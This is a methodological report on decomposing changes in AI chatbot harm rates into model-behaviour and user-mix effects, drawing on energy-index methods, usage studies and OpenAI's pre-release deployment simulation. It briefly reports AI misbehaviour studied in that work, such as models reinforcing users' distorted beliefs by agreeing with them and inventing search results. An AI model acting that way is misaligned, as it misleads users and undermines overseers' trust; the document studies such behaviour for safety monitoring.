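The energy that factories use per dollar of output falls when they become more efficient, but also when production moves from steel and aluminium to lighter industries. Boyd and Roop (2004), in *A Note on the Fisher Ideal Index Decomposition for Structural Change*, separated these two causes with a chained Fisher index, treating each sector's energy intensity as a price and its share of output as a quantity. The algebra is the same for a harm rate, which makes this the closest precedent in another field.

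Earlier energy studies often used a Laspeyres index for both parts, which left a residual, a piece of the change that belonged to neither. Fisher's formula leaves no residual, but for the chatbot the two Laspeyres indexes multiply to 0.792 × 1.639 = 1.298 instead of 1.270. A 2% discrepancy is tolerable, but Boyd and Roop cite a survey in which the residual was sometimes larger than the change the method explained.

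They applied it to 19 sectors of American manufacturing between 1983 and 1998. The percentages below follow from their yearly indexes.

| Energy per dollar of output | Total change | Change within sectors | Change in sector mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 1983–1998 | −23.5% | −12.0% | −13.1% |
| Other energy, 1983–1998 | −28.7% | −20.3% | −10.5% |
| Other energy, 1983–1988 | −14.9% | −24.6% | +13.0% |
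| Other energy, 1988–1990 | +5.9% | +15.7% | −8.5% |

Roughly half of the fall in electricity intensity came from the changing mix of industries, so attributing the whole fall to efficiency would overstate the efficiency gain about twofold. (Boyd and Roop's text puts the decline in electricity intensity at 0.3% a year, but their table implies about 1.8%.) For other forms of energy, mainly fossil fuels, the recovery of heavy industry in the mid-1980s hid much of a large gain in efficiency, as the growth in personal conversations did for the chatbot. Between 1988 and 1990, energy use within sectors rose by almost 16%, but the total rose by only 6% because the mix shifted towards less energy-intensive industries. A safety team should worry most about this last pattern, since a modest rise in the overall harm rate would hide how much the model had deteriorated.

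Boyd and Roop also point out that the energy used in each sector has to add up to the total, but the measures of activity don't have to share a unit. An analyst can use floor space for offices and passenger-miles for transport. By the same logic, a company could count harmful events per conversation for its chatbot and per completed task for its coding agents, and still calculate a single behaviour index. It could no longer describe the mix in percentages of all traffic, because adding conversations to tasks is meaningless.

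The comparison with energy makes harm rates seem better measured than they are. A meter can count kilowatt-hours, and a kilowatt-hour was the same in 1983 as in 1998, but a reply is recorded as harmful only if a grader labels it that way.

#### The logarithmic alternative

Many energy analysts prefer a different formula, the logarithmic mean Divisia index (LMDI). Ang compared the available methods in 2004 and favoured this one, as *The LMDI approach to decomposition analysis* (2005) reports. It resembles the Törnqvist index in averaging the logarithms of the changes, but chooses the weights so that no residual remains. The weights rely on the logarithmic mean of two numbers,

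L(a, b) = (a − b) / ln(a / b)

Let v = s × r be a category's contribution to the overall harm rate. In the most common version, the behaviour index is

exp[Σ w × ln(r₁ / r₀)], where w = L(v₁, v₀) / L(R₁, R₀)

and R₀ and R₁ are the observed overall rates. The mix index has the same weights with shares in place of rates. For the chatbot the results are 0.784 and 1.621, against Fisher's 0.783 and 1.622. De Boer and Rodrigues (2019), in *Decomposition analysis*, also found close agreement when they split the change in Dutch carbon emissions between 2004 and 2005 into five factors. In the electricity and gas sector, the effect of lower emissions per unit of output was 0.9093 by Fisher's method and 0.9102 by this one.

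De Boer and Rodrigues recommend the logarithmic methods for most purposes because they are easier to program when there are many factors. A generalised Fisher index for five factors requires 16 combinations for each factor. One of the logarithmic methods, a version of LMDI, also has what they call consistency in aggregation. A company could calculate it separately for each country, combine the results, and get the same figure as from all the data at once. The Fisher index generally gives a slightly different answer when it is calculated in these two stages.

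For harm rates, however, the case for Fisher seems stronger. There are only two factors (volume separates out exactly), so ease of programming hardly matters. This version of LMDI also fails a simple test that Fisher passes. If every category's rate halves, the behaviour index should be 0.5, but with the chatbot's shift in traffic, LMDI gives 0.503. The error is tiny, but a safety team would have trouble explaining it to a regulator.

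Categories with no harmful conversations are a bigger problem, as they are for the Törnqvist index. Analysts replace the zero with a tiny positive number, 10⁻¹⁴ in de Boer and Rodrigues's program. As the substitute shrinks towards zero, LMDI attributes the entire fall in the category's harm to behaviour, even if the category also lost traffic. Fisher's formula needs no substitute and uses only the four overall rates, whereas LMDI needs a rate and a share for every category. A company that obtained its cross rates by re-running prompts could calculate Fisher's indexes without sorting conversations into categories.

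### Related methods for AI systems

No AI company appears to have published a split of a harm rate using Fisher's formula, and no researcher appears to have proposed one. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) constructs a quality-adjusted index for the price of AI. Research on the performance of AI models is closer to the study of harm rates, but it usually uses additive methods.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses the Shapley value from game theory to divide a change in a model's performance among the data distributions that shifted. This method changes the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each factor's effect across the orders. With two factors, the model can change either before or after the users, and averaging over these two orders gives the same result as Bennet's method. For the chatbot, it would again be −17.6 and +34.1.

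*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses a different method. One of its examples is a model that predicts employment, trained on data from West Virginia and applied in Maryland. The method compares error rates in the two places on a third, shared population, and attributes the remaining change to the shifts from the first population to the shared one and from the shared one to the second. It therefore doesn't require estimating how a model performs on people for whom one of the places has no data. However, the main comparison describes a population that neither place has.

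The nearest precedent in routine monitoring comes from banking. Lenders judge credit scores partly by how well they separate borrowers who repay from those who default. When this measure drops, the bank has to find out whether the model has decayed or the portfolio has changed. In *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, Wang (2026) first sets aside products that exist in only one of the two periods, then reweights the old data to match the new mix of the remaining products. The difference between the old result and the reweighted one is the mix effect, and the rest is investigated further as possible model failure. In the notation used here, Wang computes R(0, 1) but never R(1, 0). The treatment of new products is worth copying, because a category with no past traffic has no old rate, so Fisher's formula can't be applied to it without some adjustment. Using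 only one cross rate is harder to defend as a general measure, though it does describe the customers the bank has now.

An exact split can also separate the components of a change in the model's behaviour. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) studies ambiguous questions to which a model may give a stereotyped answer. The rate of such answers is the probability that the model answers at all, multiplied by the probability that an answer is stereotyped. A safety stage in training lowered the rate by about 9.1 percentage points. Less frequent answering contributed −9.56 points, and the change in the answers themselves contributed +0.445. The model gave fewer stereotyped answers because it declined more questions, and the answers it still gave were, if anything, more likely to be stereotyped. A behaviour index would show the overall improvement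 but not that it came from the model answering less often.

The split also depends on what counts as mix. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) examines Chatbot Arena, where people choose between the answers of two models. With the set of opponents held constant, the win rate of Anthropic's Claude family rose by 2.5 points (uncertainty range −0.4 to +5.5). With the set of competing Claude models also held constant, the change was −0.01. Companies often serve several models under one product name, so the same issue arises when users move from an older model to a safer one. A company can count the resulting gain as behaviour or as mix, but it has to state which it chose.

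### When the old and new mixes give opposite answers

In the chatbot example, the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes agree that the model improved, by 21% or 22.5%. They needn't agree. Suppose that a company has two categories, coding and emotional support. Under the old model, both have a harm rate of 100 per 100,000. The new model lowers the rate in coding to 50 but raises it in emotional support to 150. Meanwhile coding shrinks from 90% of the traffic to 10%, and emotional support grows from 10% to 90%. The four overall rates are:

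| | Old mix | New mix |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 100 |
| New model | 60 | 140 |

The behaviour index is 0.6 on the old mix, an improvement of 40%, but 1.4 on the new mix, a deterioration of 40%. Fisher's behaviour index is √(0.6 × 1.4) = 0.917, and its mix index is √(1.000 × 2.333) = 1.528. Their product is 1.4, the ratio of the new overall harm rate to the old one.

Today's users face a harm rate of 140 with the new model, but they would have faced 100 with the old one. With the old model, the change in users would have made no difference to the rate. Taken at face value, however, the Fisher indices mean that the model improved by 8% and that the change in users caused the increase in harm, two conclusions that would suit the company.

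The index falls below 1 only because a geometric mean gives more weight to a fall of 40% than to a rise of 40%, since it takes a rise of 67% to undo such a fall. Bennet's formula weights the fall and the rise equally, and gives 0 for behaviour and +40 points for the mix. LMDI gives 0.992 for behaviour and 1.411 for the mix. Wang's ordering, which compares the two models on the new mix, would attribute all 40 points of the increase to the model and none to the mix. These are all exact splits of the same data.

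Kitagawa's three-part version describes the situation better than any of them. Measured from the starting point, behaviour contributes −40, the mix contributes 0, and the interaction contributes +80. Neither change would have raised the harm rate by itself. It rose because emotional support grew while the model got worse at it, and no formula can determine how much of a joint effect belongs to each cause. Fisher's formula removes the residual by sharing it equally between the two indexes, an even-handed accounting convention with no deeper justification.

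A swing of 80 percentage points is extreme, although a comparison across several years or the launch of a popular companion app might bring a company closer to it. The two indexes can move in opposite directions after a much smaller swing. With the same rates, a shift from 55% coding to 45% would produce a Laspeyres index of 0.95 and a Paasche index of 1.05. This can happen only if the model improves in some categories and gets worse in others, because if every category moves in the same direction, both indexes move that way too.

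The gap between the indexes is therefore worth publishing. Dividing the Paasche behaviour index by the Laspeyres one gives

R(1, 1) × R(0, 0) / [R(1, 0) × R(0, 1)]

which is also the residual that troubled the energy analysts. The mix indexes have exactly the same ratio, so a single number covers both. For the first chatbot it is 0.979, and for the second it is 2.333. A value below 1 means that traffic moved towards categories where the model had improved more than average, in proportional terms, and a value above 1 means the opposite. In the second case it would send a safety team straight to emotional support.

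A company should report the Laspeyres and Paasche indices for both behaviour and mix alongside Fisher's. When the two are close, Fisher's index is a reasonable single figure. When they fall on opposite sides of 1, the company shouldn't announce an improvement or a deterioration without saying which users it means. The decision whether to keep the new model in service affects current users, so the relevant figure is the Paasche index of 1.4.

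## Choosing the categories that define the mix

The worked examples assume that personal conversations are of the same kind in periods 0 and 1, which is seldom true of real traffic. When the assumption fails, Fisher's two indexes still multiply to the correct total, so checking their product won't reveal that the split is wrong.

### A shift inside one category

Suppose the chatbot's personal and emotional category contains everyday advice, with a harm rate of 200 per 100,000, and acute crises, with a rate of 1,000. In period 0 a quarter of these conversations are crises, so the rate for the whole category is 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 1,000 = 400, as before. In period 1 the company runs the same model, but half of the personal conversations are now crises.

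| Category | Share, period 0 | Share, period 1 | Harm rate per 100,000, both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60% | 60% | 10 |
| General writing and advice | 30% | 30% | 50 |
| Everyday personal advice | 7.5% | 5% | 200 |
| Acute crises | 2.5% | 5% | 1,000 |

The overall harm rate rises from 61 to 81, a factor of 1.328. A company that uses all four rows gets a behaviour index of 1.000 and a mix index of 1.328, which is correct because the model hasn't changed. A company that uses a single category for personal conversations sees their share stay at 10% while their harm rate rises from 400 to 600. Its behaviour index is 1.328 and its mix index is 1.000, so it may spend months looking for a fault in the model.

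With two subgroups, the error in the category's rate equals the change in one subgroup's share of the category times the difference between the two harm rates. Here the error is 0.25 × 800 = 200 per 100,000. A category does not need to be split if its subgroups have similar harm rates or keep steady shares.

The same error can make a company look better than it should. In the original example, the rate for personal conversations fell from 400 to 300, an apparent improvement of 25%. The company's three-row table doesn't show whether the share of crises within that category also changed. If it had dropped from 25% to 12.5%, an unchanged model would have produced the same fall. If it had instead risen to 50%, the new model must have improved far more than it seemed to. Halving the rate in both subgroups would have brought the category's rate to 300, and the behaviour index would then be 0.590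 instead of 0.783.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, by Tiffany Cai, Hongseok Namkoong and Steve Yadlowsky, gives a real example of such a hidden shift. A model predicted employment correctly for 70% of people in West Virginia but only 61% in Maryland. The researchers had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland. Their method attributed 6.3 percentage points of the drop to a changed relationship between people's characteristics and their employment, and only about 2 points to a different mix of people. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Some of this gain may reflect a better model, but much of the apparent change in the relationship was probably a difference in education, which the method had no data on.

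### New users and changed habits

The right categories depend on how traffic shifts. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot attached to a search engine, from April to September 2024. They sampled about 1,000 conversations a day to follow the population as a whole, and separately collected the full histories of 11,905 users. A language model labelled the purpose of each conversation. In the population sample, the shares of several purposes rose or fell considerably within six months.

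| Purpose of the conversation | First ten days | Last ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a simple fact | 62.4% | 49.2% |
| Gathering information on a more complex question | 12.7% | 19.2% |
| Generating text | 6.1% | 11.6% |
| Finding a website | 5.3% | 1.7% |

Between the first and last quarters of individual users' histories, their messages became 6–10% more complex, and the share of tasks they completed rose by no more than 2%. The corresponding changes in the population were about three times as large. Hicke and Tomlinson attribute the gap to the arrival of new users with different habits. Their best evidence comes from people who used Copilot on no more than four days and so had little time to learn. Among them, later arrivals behaved differently from earlier ones, in ways that matched the population's trends.

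The design probably exaggerates the influence of newcomers. To identify people's first conversations, the researchers excluded everyone who had used Copilot between January and March, so both samples lack the established users who would have diluted any trend among newcomers. Averages can also hide individuals who move in opposite directions. Still, newcomers clearly mattered, and a safety team would want to know about them.

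Over a longer period, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found a large change in how individuals used it. They recruited 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through an online work platform and paid them to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. To separate changed habits from a changing population, they formed a panel of the 530 users with at least 30 conversations spread over at least a year. For 449 of them, they could compare the first three active months with the last three, typically 20 months later.

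The average panel member's share of conversations expressing emotions, statements or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12.0 to 15.3), and the share rose for 81% of panel members. Requests for information fell by 10.6 points and requests to carry out a task by 3.0. The quarterly figures for people who started in 2022–23 and people who started in 2024 moved almost in parallel, on average only 2.7 points apart, so later arrivals can't account for the trend.

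The label for expressive conversations is much less reliable than the confidence interval suggests. A human reader checked 194 conversations and agreed with only 35% of the classifier's "expressive" labels. Many of the conversations where the reader disagreed combined a personal disclosure with an ordinary request. Part of the rise may therefore be people adding more about themselves to questions they already asked. That would still matter for a harm rate, because a question about a medicine is riskier when the person asking has just described a health crisis.

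These findings are compatible with the Copilot study, which covered six months of a search product and had no expressive category among its nine purposes. But they show that categories based on users alone are insufficient. Sorting people by when they joined would capture much of the shift at Copilot, but it would miss the shift in the four-country panel, where the same people moved from one kind of conversation to another.

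The mix can change even if each person's conversations stay the same, because some people start to use the model more. *PRISM-X* (2026) surveyed the same people in 2023 and 2025. Daily users rose from 5.3% to 32.3% of the group, and 76% of participants were using AI more often than in 2023. Yet when shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. If the people who increased their use the most also tend to have the riskiest conversations, the harm rate will rise.

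Shifts within a topic are also easy to find. Anthropic (2025) compared conversations on Claude.ai over eight months. Coding remained the largest use, but within it the creation of new programs gained 4.5 percentage points while debugging lost 2.9, a change that a company with a single category for coding would have missed. Across all topics, the share of conversations in which users handed over a complete task rose from 27% to 39%. Anthropic released better models and new features in the same months, and its customer base broadened, so the figures can't show which of these was responsible.

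### The rise in the Claude feedback data

Sharma and colleagues found a rise like the invented chatbot's in real rated conversations with Claude. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary ones. Their sample contained 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025, with about 43,000 from each month except the last. The same Claude models graded the whole sample using the same instructions, so a change of grader can't explain the trend.

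Disempowerment potential, the researchers' term for the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs or choices, rose most sharply around June 2025, though moderate or severe cases stayed below 10% of interactions. Signs of user vulnerability also became more common, and by November about 4% of interactions showed moderate vulnerability. The share of interactions with evidence that the user had adopted a false belief reached about 1% in August, then fell partway back.

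Sharma and colleagues sorted the interactions into 20 subjects. The six with the highest rates, which included mental health and personal relationships, all grew as a share of interactions, while software development's share fell. Since the rates within those six also rose, a Fisher split by subject should give mix and behaviour indices both above 1.

The increase within subjects may have been widespread. In mental health, the months with the largest share of traffic also tended to have the highest rates of disempowerment potential (correlation 0.92). In software development the correlation was −0.92, but software's share was falling, which suggests that its rate was rising too. Either a model that had become worse at everything or a change in the people who leave ratings would produce this pattern.

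Ratings are a poor guide to all traffic because people choose what to rate. Suppose that users rate 1,000 conversations about relationships and 80 are risky, or 8%. If a more capable model then leads to 200 fewer complaints about useless answers, the same 80 risky conversations are 10% of the remaining 800. Sharma and colleagues suggest that something like this may have happened as Claude improved. The share of ratings that were positive rose from 75.7% to 83.6%, but if the only change had been the loss of harmless complaints, the rate of risky conversations in the whole sample would have grown by only about a tenth (83.6 / 75.7 = 1.104). Changes in who leaves positive ratings could have had a larger effect. Users gave conversations with disempowerment potential more positive ratings than average, so the decision to rate may well depend on the behaviour the researchers wanted to measure.

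If people also became more willing to confide in Claude, more conversations within each subject would involve a vulnerable person, just as crises became more common within the invented personal category. Sharma and colleagues considered it unlikely that users' lives had become so much more troubled in a year, but they couldn't tell whether users had become more open or the raters were a different group.

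The researchers also could not rule out the two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, as a cause. A new version may also change who uses Claude, what they tell it and which conversations they rate, so even a sudden jump on the day of a release would have been ambiguous. A behaviour index calculated from the 20 subjects would combine all these explanations in one number, so the researchers were right to leave the cause open.

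### Comparing the possible categories

Topic is a natural starting point because harm rates differ so much between subjects, but broad topics combine very different requests. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that the "practical guidance" group in OpenAI's published scheme covers questions about both symptoms and religious practice. They used software to group similar conversations separately in each country, which produced between 36 and 53 topics, including health and wellness, which made up 8.0% of conversations in India and 9.2% in Brazil. A company could find its topics in the same way, but it should group the conversations from both periods together, write down the definitions, and keep them fixed. If it repeated the grouping each quarter, the categories would differ between periods.

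Language may add less than expected, because in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data it was mostly a stand-in for topic. In India, 89% of the conversations in which users requested a task were in English, compared with 69% of the expressive ones. But among conversations on the same topic, the median gap across the four countries was only 0.8 points. Language and the user's region are still worth recording because a model may serve some groups less well than others. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, found that even moderate shifts in prompts went with an average performance loss of 73%, and that the problem was particularly common across user groups and regions. They studied instruction following, so their result is only indirect evidence about harm.

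Grouping users by account age can hide changes in the kind of people who join. People who joined Copilot in September 2024 tended to use it differently from those who joined in April, but a category for accounts less than a month old would put them together and hide this shift, which Hicke and Tomlinson found. Grouping by joining date keeps them apart, but then the September group has no earlier harm rate for comparison. The number of days on which people use the service may be more informative. Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within a typical user's history, and people who became heavy users already differed from others in their earliest conversations. A company can't identify future heavy users at that point, so it would have to rely on past use.

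Product tier, such as free or paid, comes from billing records, and the choice between voice and text comes from the company's logs, so neither needs a classifier. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) examined people's ChatGPT histories and found that they increasingly treated it as a companion, especially when they talked to it by voice. Both categories are accurate and easy to collect, but coarse. A price cut can also change a tier's membership overnight.

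The most direct approach is to sort prompts into risk bands, using a classifier that reads only the user's words and estimates how likely the request is to lead to a harmful reply. In the invented example, this would separate crises from everyday advice on the same topic. Conversations within a band have similar expected harm, so shifts within it distort the comparison little. The company must use the same classifier in both periods. If it trained the classifier on the old model's failures, the classifier may miss requests that only the new model handles badly, so the company should keep topic as a second check. For a general chatbot, combining topic with prompt risk seems the best starting point.

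### Categories that depend on the reply

Sorting conversations by whether the model refused the request can make a change in the model look like a change in users. Suppose the old model answers 80% of a certain kind of request and refuses the rest. Its answers have a harm rate of 500 per 100,000 and its refusals have none, so the overall rate is 400. The new model answers only 40% of the same requests, with the same harm rate when it answers, so the overall rate falls to 200.

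The users have asked for the same things, so the behaviour index should be 0.5. But if the categories are "answered" and "refused", their harm rates are still 500 and 0, and only their shares have changed. Fisher's formula then gives a behaviour index of 1 and a mix index of 0.5, which attributes the whole improvement to the users. The same error would occur with the Korean language model that gave fewer stereotyped answers mainly because it answered less often. Refusals therefore can't define the mix, though they can help explain a change in behaviour after one has measured it.

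Less obvious categories have the same defect. Conversation length depends partly on how the model replies, and so does everything the user writes after the first reply. In most of the patterns of distorted belief that Sharma and colleagues identified, the distortion grew during the conversation, as users sought agreement, received it and built on it. If a company sorted these exchanges by how extreme the user's final message was, it would attribute to users a difference that the model had helped to create. The vulnerability labels in the Claude data are also unreliable for testing whether more vulnerable users caused the rise, because a warmer model may lead users to disclose more.

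The safest rule is to use only what the company knew before the model's first reply: the opening message, the language, the type of account and the medium. But some people begin with "Hi" and mention a crisis ten messages later, so categories based on opening messages capture less of the mix. For long conversations, a company might sort each reply by the conversation up to that point, but the model's earlier replies would then influence the categories. The company can calculate the split both ways and treat a large difference between the results as a warning.

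### Hidden mix and empty cells

Finer categories leave less room for hidden shifts, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 20 topics, ten languages, three account ages, two product tiers and five levels of prompt risk, a company would have 6,000 categories. A sample of 200,000 conversations would put an average of 33 in each. At the invented chatbot's rate of 61 per 100,000, the whole sample would contain about 122 harmful conversations, so at least 5,878 categories would have none. Harm rates for such small categories have large sampling errors. Some categories would also have no conversations in one of the periods, and a cross rate can't be calculated without a harm rate for every category in the other period's mix.

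The best way to limit the number of categories is to add detail only where it can change the result. Coding contributes 6 of the 61 harmful conversations per 100,000. If a hidden shift doubled the harm rate in coding, the total would rise by 10%, while the same doubling in personal conversations would raise it by 66%. A company should therefore divide personal conversations finely, perhaps by subject and level of distress, and leave coding in one or two large groups. These groupings need revision when a small category grows quickly or a new kind of coding request turns out to be dangerous.

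A company can also test its choice by repeating the calculation with finer categories. In the example at the start of this section, dividing one category in two moved the behaviour index from 1.328 to 1.000. If the index keeps changing as the categories get finer, it isn't ready to publish. It is more credible once it stabilises, but it might still be wrong if none of the categories captures the feature that matters. For example, Cai and colleagues could not have discovered the role of education by using finer categories of age and occupation.

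### Following the same users

Tracking the same users in both periods removes some differences that no category captures, such as personality and fixed circumstances. If the harm rate rises among these users, newcomers can't be the reason. Comparing groups that joined at different times also helps. If the harm rate jumps in every group in the week of a new release, the release becomes a more plausible cause, although a news event that week could have a similar effect.

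But a panel holds only the people constant. In the four-country study, their conversations changed a lot, and the researchers couldn't tell whether people had learned that sharing personal details leads to better answers or were sharing more because ChatGPT had become more conversational. A company should therefore sort a panel's conversations into categories too.

Panels also overrepresent committed users. The 530 people in the four-country panel were 42% of the donors but produced 78% of the classified conversations. The panel omits people who tried ChatGPT briefly and left, some perhaps because of a bad reply. It also excludes newcomers by design, although they may be the people a safety team most needs to understand. The panel result therefore describes established users and shouldn't replace the split for all traffic.

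Roy Chowdhury and Garimella gave each person equal weight in their within-user comparison, whereas a harm rate gives each conversation equal weight. Someone who goes from one conversation a month to one a day still counts once in the within-user comparison, but counts about thirty times as much as before in the harm rate. For a harm rate, a company should weight by conversations and show separately how much of the mix effect comes from people changing how often they use the model.

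Following people requires a reliable and lawful way to link their conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson used anonymous identifiers derived from account logins and cookies, and reported only averages over more than 200 users. They also studied WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that could be linked only by scrambled internet addresses. Several people on one network may share an address, and one person who changes devices may have more than one, so they treated those histories with caution.

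### Reweighting instead of sorting

Categories turn gradual differences into sharp ones. DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), a method from Cai and colleagues, can use continuous features instead. For a chatbot, these might include a risk score for the prompt and an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text.

The analyst first combines equal numbers of conversations from the two periods and trains a classifier to predict which period each one came from. The classifier uses each conversation's features to estimate the probability π that it came from period 1. The analyst then weights each conversation from period 0 by π and each one from period 1 by 1 − π. Kinds of conversation that are common in both periods keep substantial weight, while those typical of only one period get little weight. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, the two weighted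 samples have the same mix.

This shared mix lies between the old and new ones. If a kind of conversation has share p in period 0 and q in period 1, its share of the shared mix is proportional to pq / (p + q). For the original chatbot, with its three categories, the shared mix is 55.7% coding, 30.7% general writing and 13.6% personal conversations. The old model has a harm rate of 75.4 per 100,000 on this mix, and the new model has a rate of 59.1. The total change then has three parts:

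- from the old mix to the shared mix, with the old model: 75.4 − 61 = +14.4
- from the old model to the new one, on the shared mix: 59.1 − 75.4 = −16.3
- from the shared mix to the new mix, with the new model: 77.5 − 59.1 = +18.4

This method gives −16.3 for behaviour and +32.8 for the mix, which add up to the observed rise of 16.5. Bennet's formula gave −17.6 and +34.1. As a ratio, the behaviour effect is 59.1 / 75.4 = 0.784, almost identical to Fisher's 0.783. The ratio also passes the time reversal test, because the shared mix is the same in both directions.

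Reweighting can't settle cases where the old and new mixes lead to opposite conclusions. For the company whose traffic moved from 90% coding to 90% emotional support, the shared mix is half coding and half emotional support. Both models have a harm rate of 100 on that mix, so the method shows no change in behaviour, although today's users are 40% worse off with the new model.

Its main advantage is that nobody has to draw boundaries between categories, but the choice of features matters just as much. Cai and colleagues tested two models that identify land use from satellite images, and compared images from before 2013 with images from 2016 onwards. Both models lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy. DISDE attributed the whole loss to a different mix of images when it used the ordinary model's learned features. When it used features from the other model, which had been trained to represent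 old and new images in the same way, it attributed 5.3 of the 7.0 points to a changed relationship between the features and the correct answers. An embedding that gives almost the same numbers to ordinary sadness and an acute crisis could likewise make a change in users look like a change in the model.

Irrelevant features cause the opposite problem. If December prompts mention Christmas and June prompts mention summer holidays, a powerful classifier may separate the two periods almost perfectly, even though the requests are equally risky. Every weight would then be close to zero. A company should give the classifier only features that could plausibly affect harm.

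### Where the two periods do not overlap

If a kind of conversation occurs in only one period, neither Fisher's formula nor reweighting can compare the two models on it. Cai and colleagues demonstrated this with an employment model trained only on data from people aged 25 or under. When they applied it to the general population, DISDE attributed 17.2 of the 17.4 points of lost accuracy to the last of its three steps, the move from the shared population to the new one. DISDE correctly traced the problem to people missing from the training data, but it could not have shown how their answers would have looked in that data, because none of them were in it.

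Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, adapted the method to panels of AI-simulated consumers. They distinguish a panel that contains the wrong people from one that gives the wrong answers for the right people. Reweighting can correct only the first error, and only where the panel and the real customers overlap. They set a rule in advance to withhold the corrected estimate when the overlap is too small, and in tests on real survey data it applied in 99 of 12,000 attempts.

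The same paper gives a reason to doubt that reweighting can correct the Claude feedback data. In simulations where people's decision to respond depended on the answers they would have given, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value at most 0.2% of the time. If people are more likely to rate a conversation because it flattered them, adjusting for topic and language won't remove the bias.

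A company can follow Tigre and Souto's example by deciding in advance how many conversations it needs from each period before it will compare them. It can then split the change for the comparable traffic and report the rest separately. Suppose the original chatbot gains a voice mode in period 1, and voice takes 10% of the traffic with a harm rate of 200 per 100,000. The other 90% has the same mix and rates as before, and so a harm rate of 77.5. The overall rate is 0.9 × 77.5 + 0.1 × 200 = 89.75. The company can split the rise from 61 to 77.5 into behaviour and mix effects, and report the remaining 12.25 as the effect of adding voice.

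The company could avoid this third item by merging spoken conversations with typed ones on the same subject. But it would then assume that the old model would have been as safe in speech as in text, and any difference would appear in the behaviour index. To test that assumption, it would have to run the old model on the spoken conversations, if that model can handle them.

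## Running old and new models on the same prompts

A company that can still run its old model can measure the cross rates directly, without sorting conversations into categories. It stores a representative sample of prompts from each period, has both models answer both samples, and gives every reply to the same grader. For the invented chatbot, whose harm rate rose from 61 to 77.5 per 100,000, large enough samples would give four rates:

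| | Prompts from period 0 | Prompts from period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | R(0, 0) = 61 | R(0, 1) = 100 |
| New model | R(1, 0) = 48.3 | R(1, 1) = 77.5 |

Only the model changes within a column, so Fisher's formula combines the two columns into the behaviour index, 0.783. Only the prompts change within a row, so the formula combines the two rows into the mix index, 1.622.

Replaying prompts in this way accounts for changes in use within a category. In the earlier example of an unchanged model, acute crises doubled as a share of personal conversations, and a company that put all personal conversations in one category got a behaviour index of 1.328. If that company replayed its period 1 prompts, the sample would include the additional crises even if nobody had labelled them. Because the model is unchanged, its old and new versions would both have a harm rate of 81 on those prompts, and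 the behaviour index would correctly be 1.000.

The company already knows R(0, 0) and R(1, 1) from its production traffic (real conversations with users), but measuring them again helps because a test environment rarely matches production exactly. It may have a different search tool, for instance, or lack a filter that blocks some replies. If all four combinations are run in the same environment, the effects of this mismatch may cancel out. Comparing the two re-measured rates with the production rates also shows how large the mismatch is.

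### How OpenAI simulates a deployment

OpenAI already does much of this under the name deployment simulation, though its aim is to forecast harm rates before a release. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. They draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one they keep the conversation up to and including that message, which they call the prefix, and discard the rest.
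2. The candidate model writes the next reply in an environment that resembles production.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers add any such kinds to their list and fix a grader prompt for each item. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, they apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

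They write 5.2 → 5.1 for GPT-5.2 answering prefixes from when GPT-5.1 was in service. If GPT-5.1 is the old model, this is R(1, 0) in this report's notation.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, of which some 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine concerned misalignment, such as inventing the result of a search. (These are types of harm, whereas the categories in the previous section were types of conversation.)

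The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, so only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcome. The researchers registered these on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved their software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the production results.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7.

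The correlation is high partly because some misbehaviours are always common and others always rare. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. In the registered test, the simulation did not significantly beat that forecast (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories.

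The simulation was better at predicting large changes than small ones. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score and the test therefore predicted no change. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, so neither did much better than chance.

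The simulation also predicted the new rate better than repeating the old rate did in eight of the 11 GPT-5.4 categories with large changes, but in only three of the other nine. The result for large changes makes the simulation look better than it is, because repeating the old rate is bound to do badly wherever the rate changed a lot, and nobody knows in advance which categories those will be.

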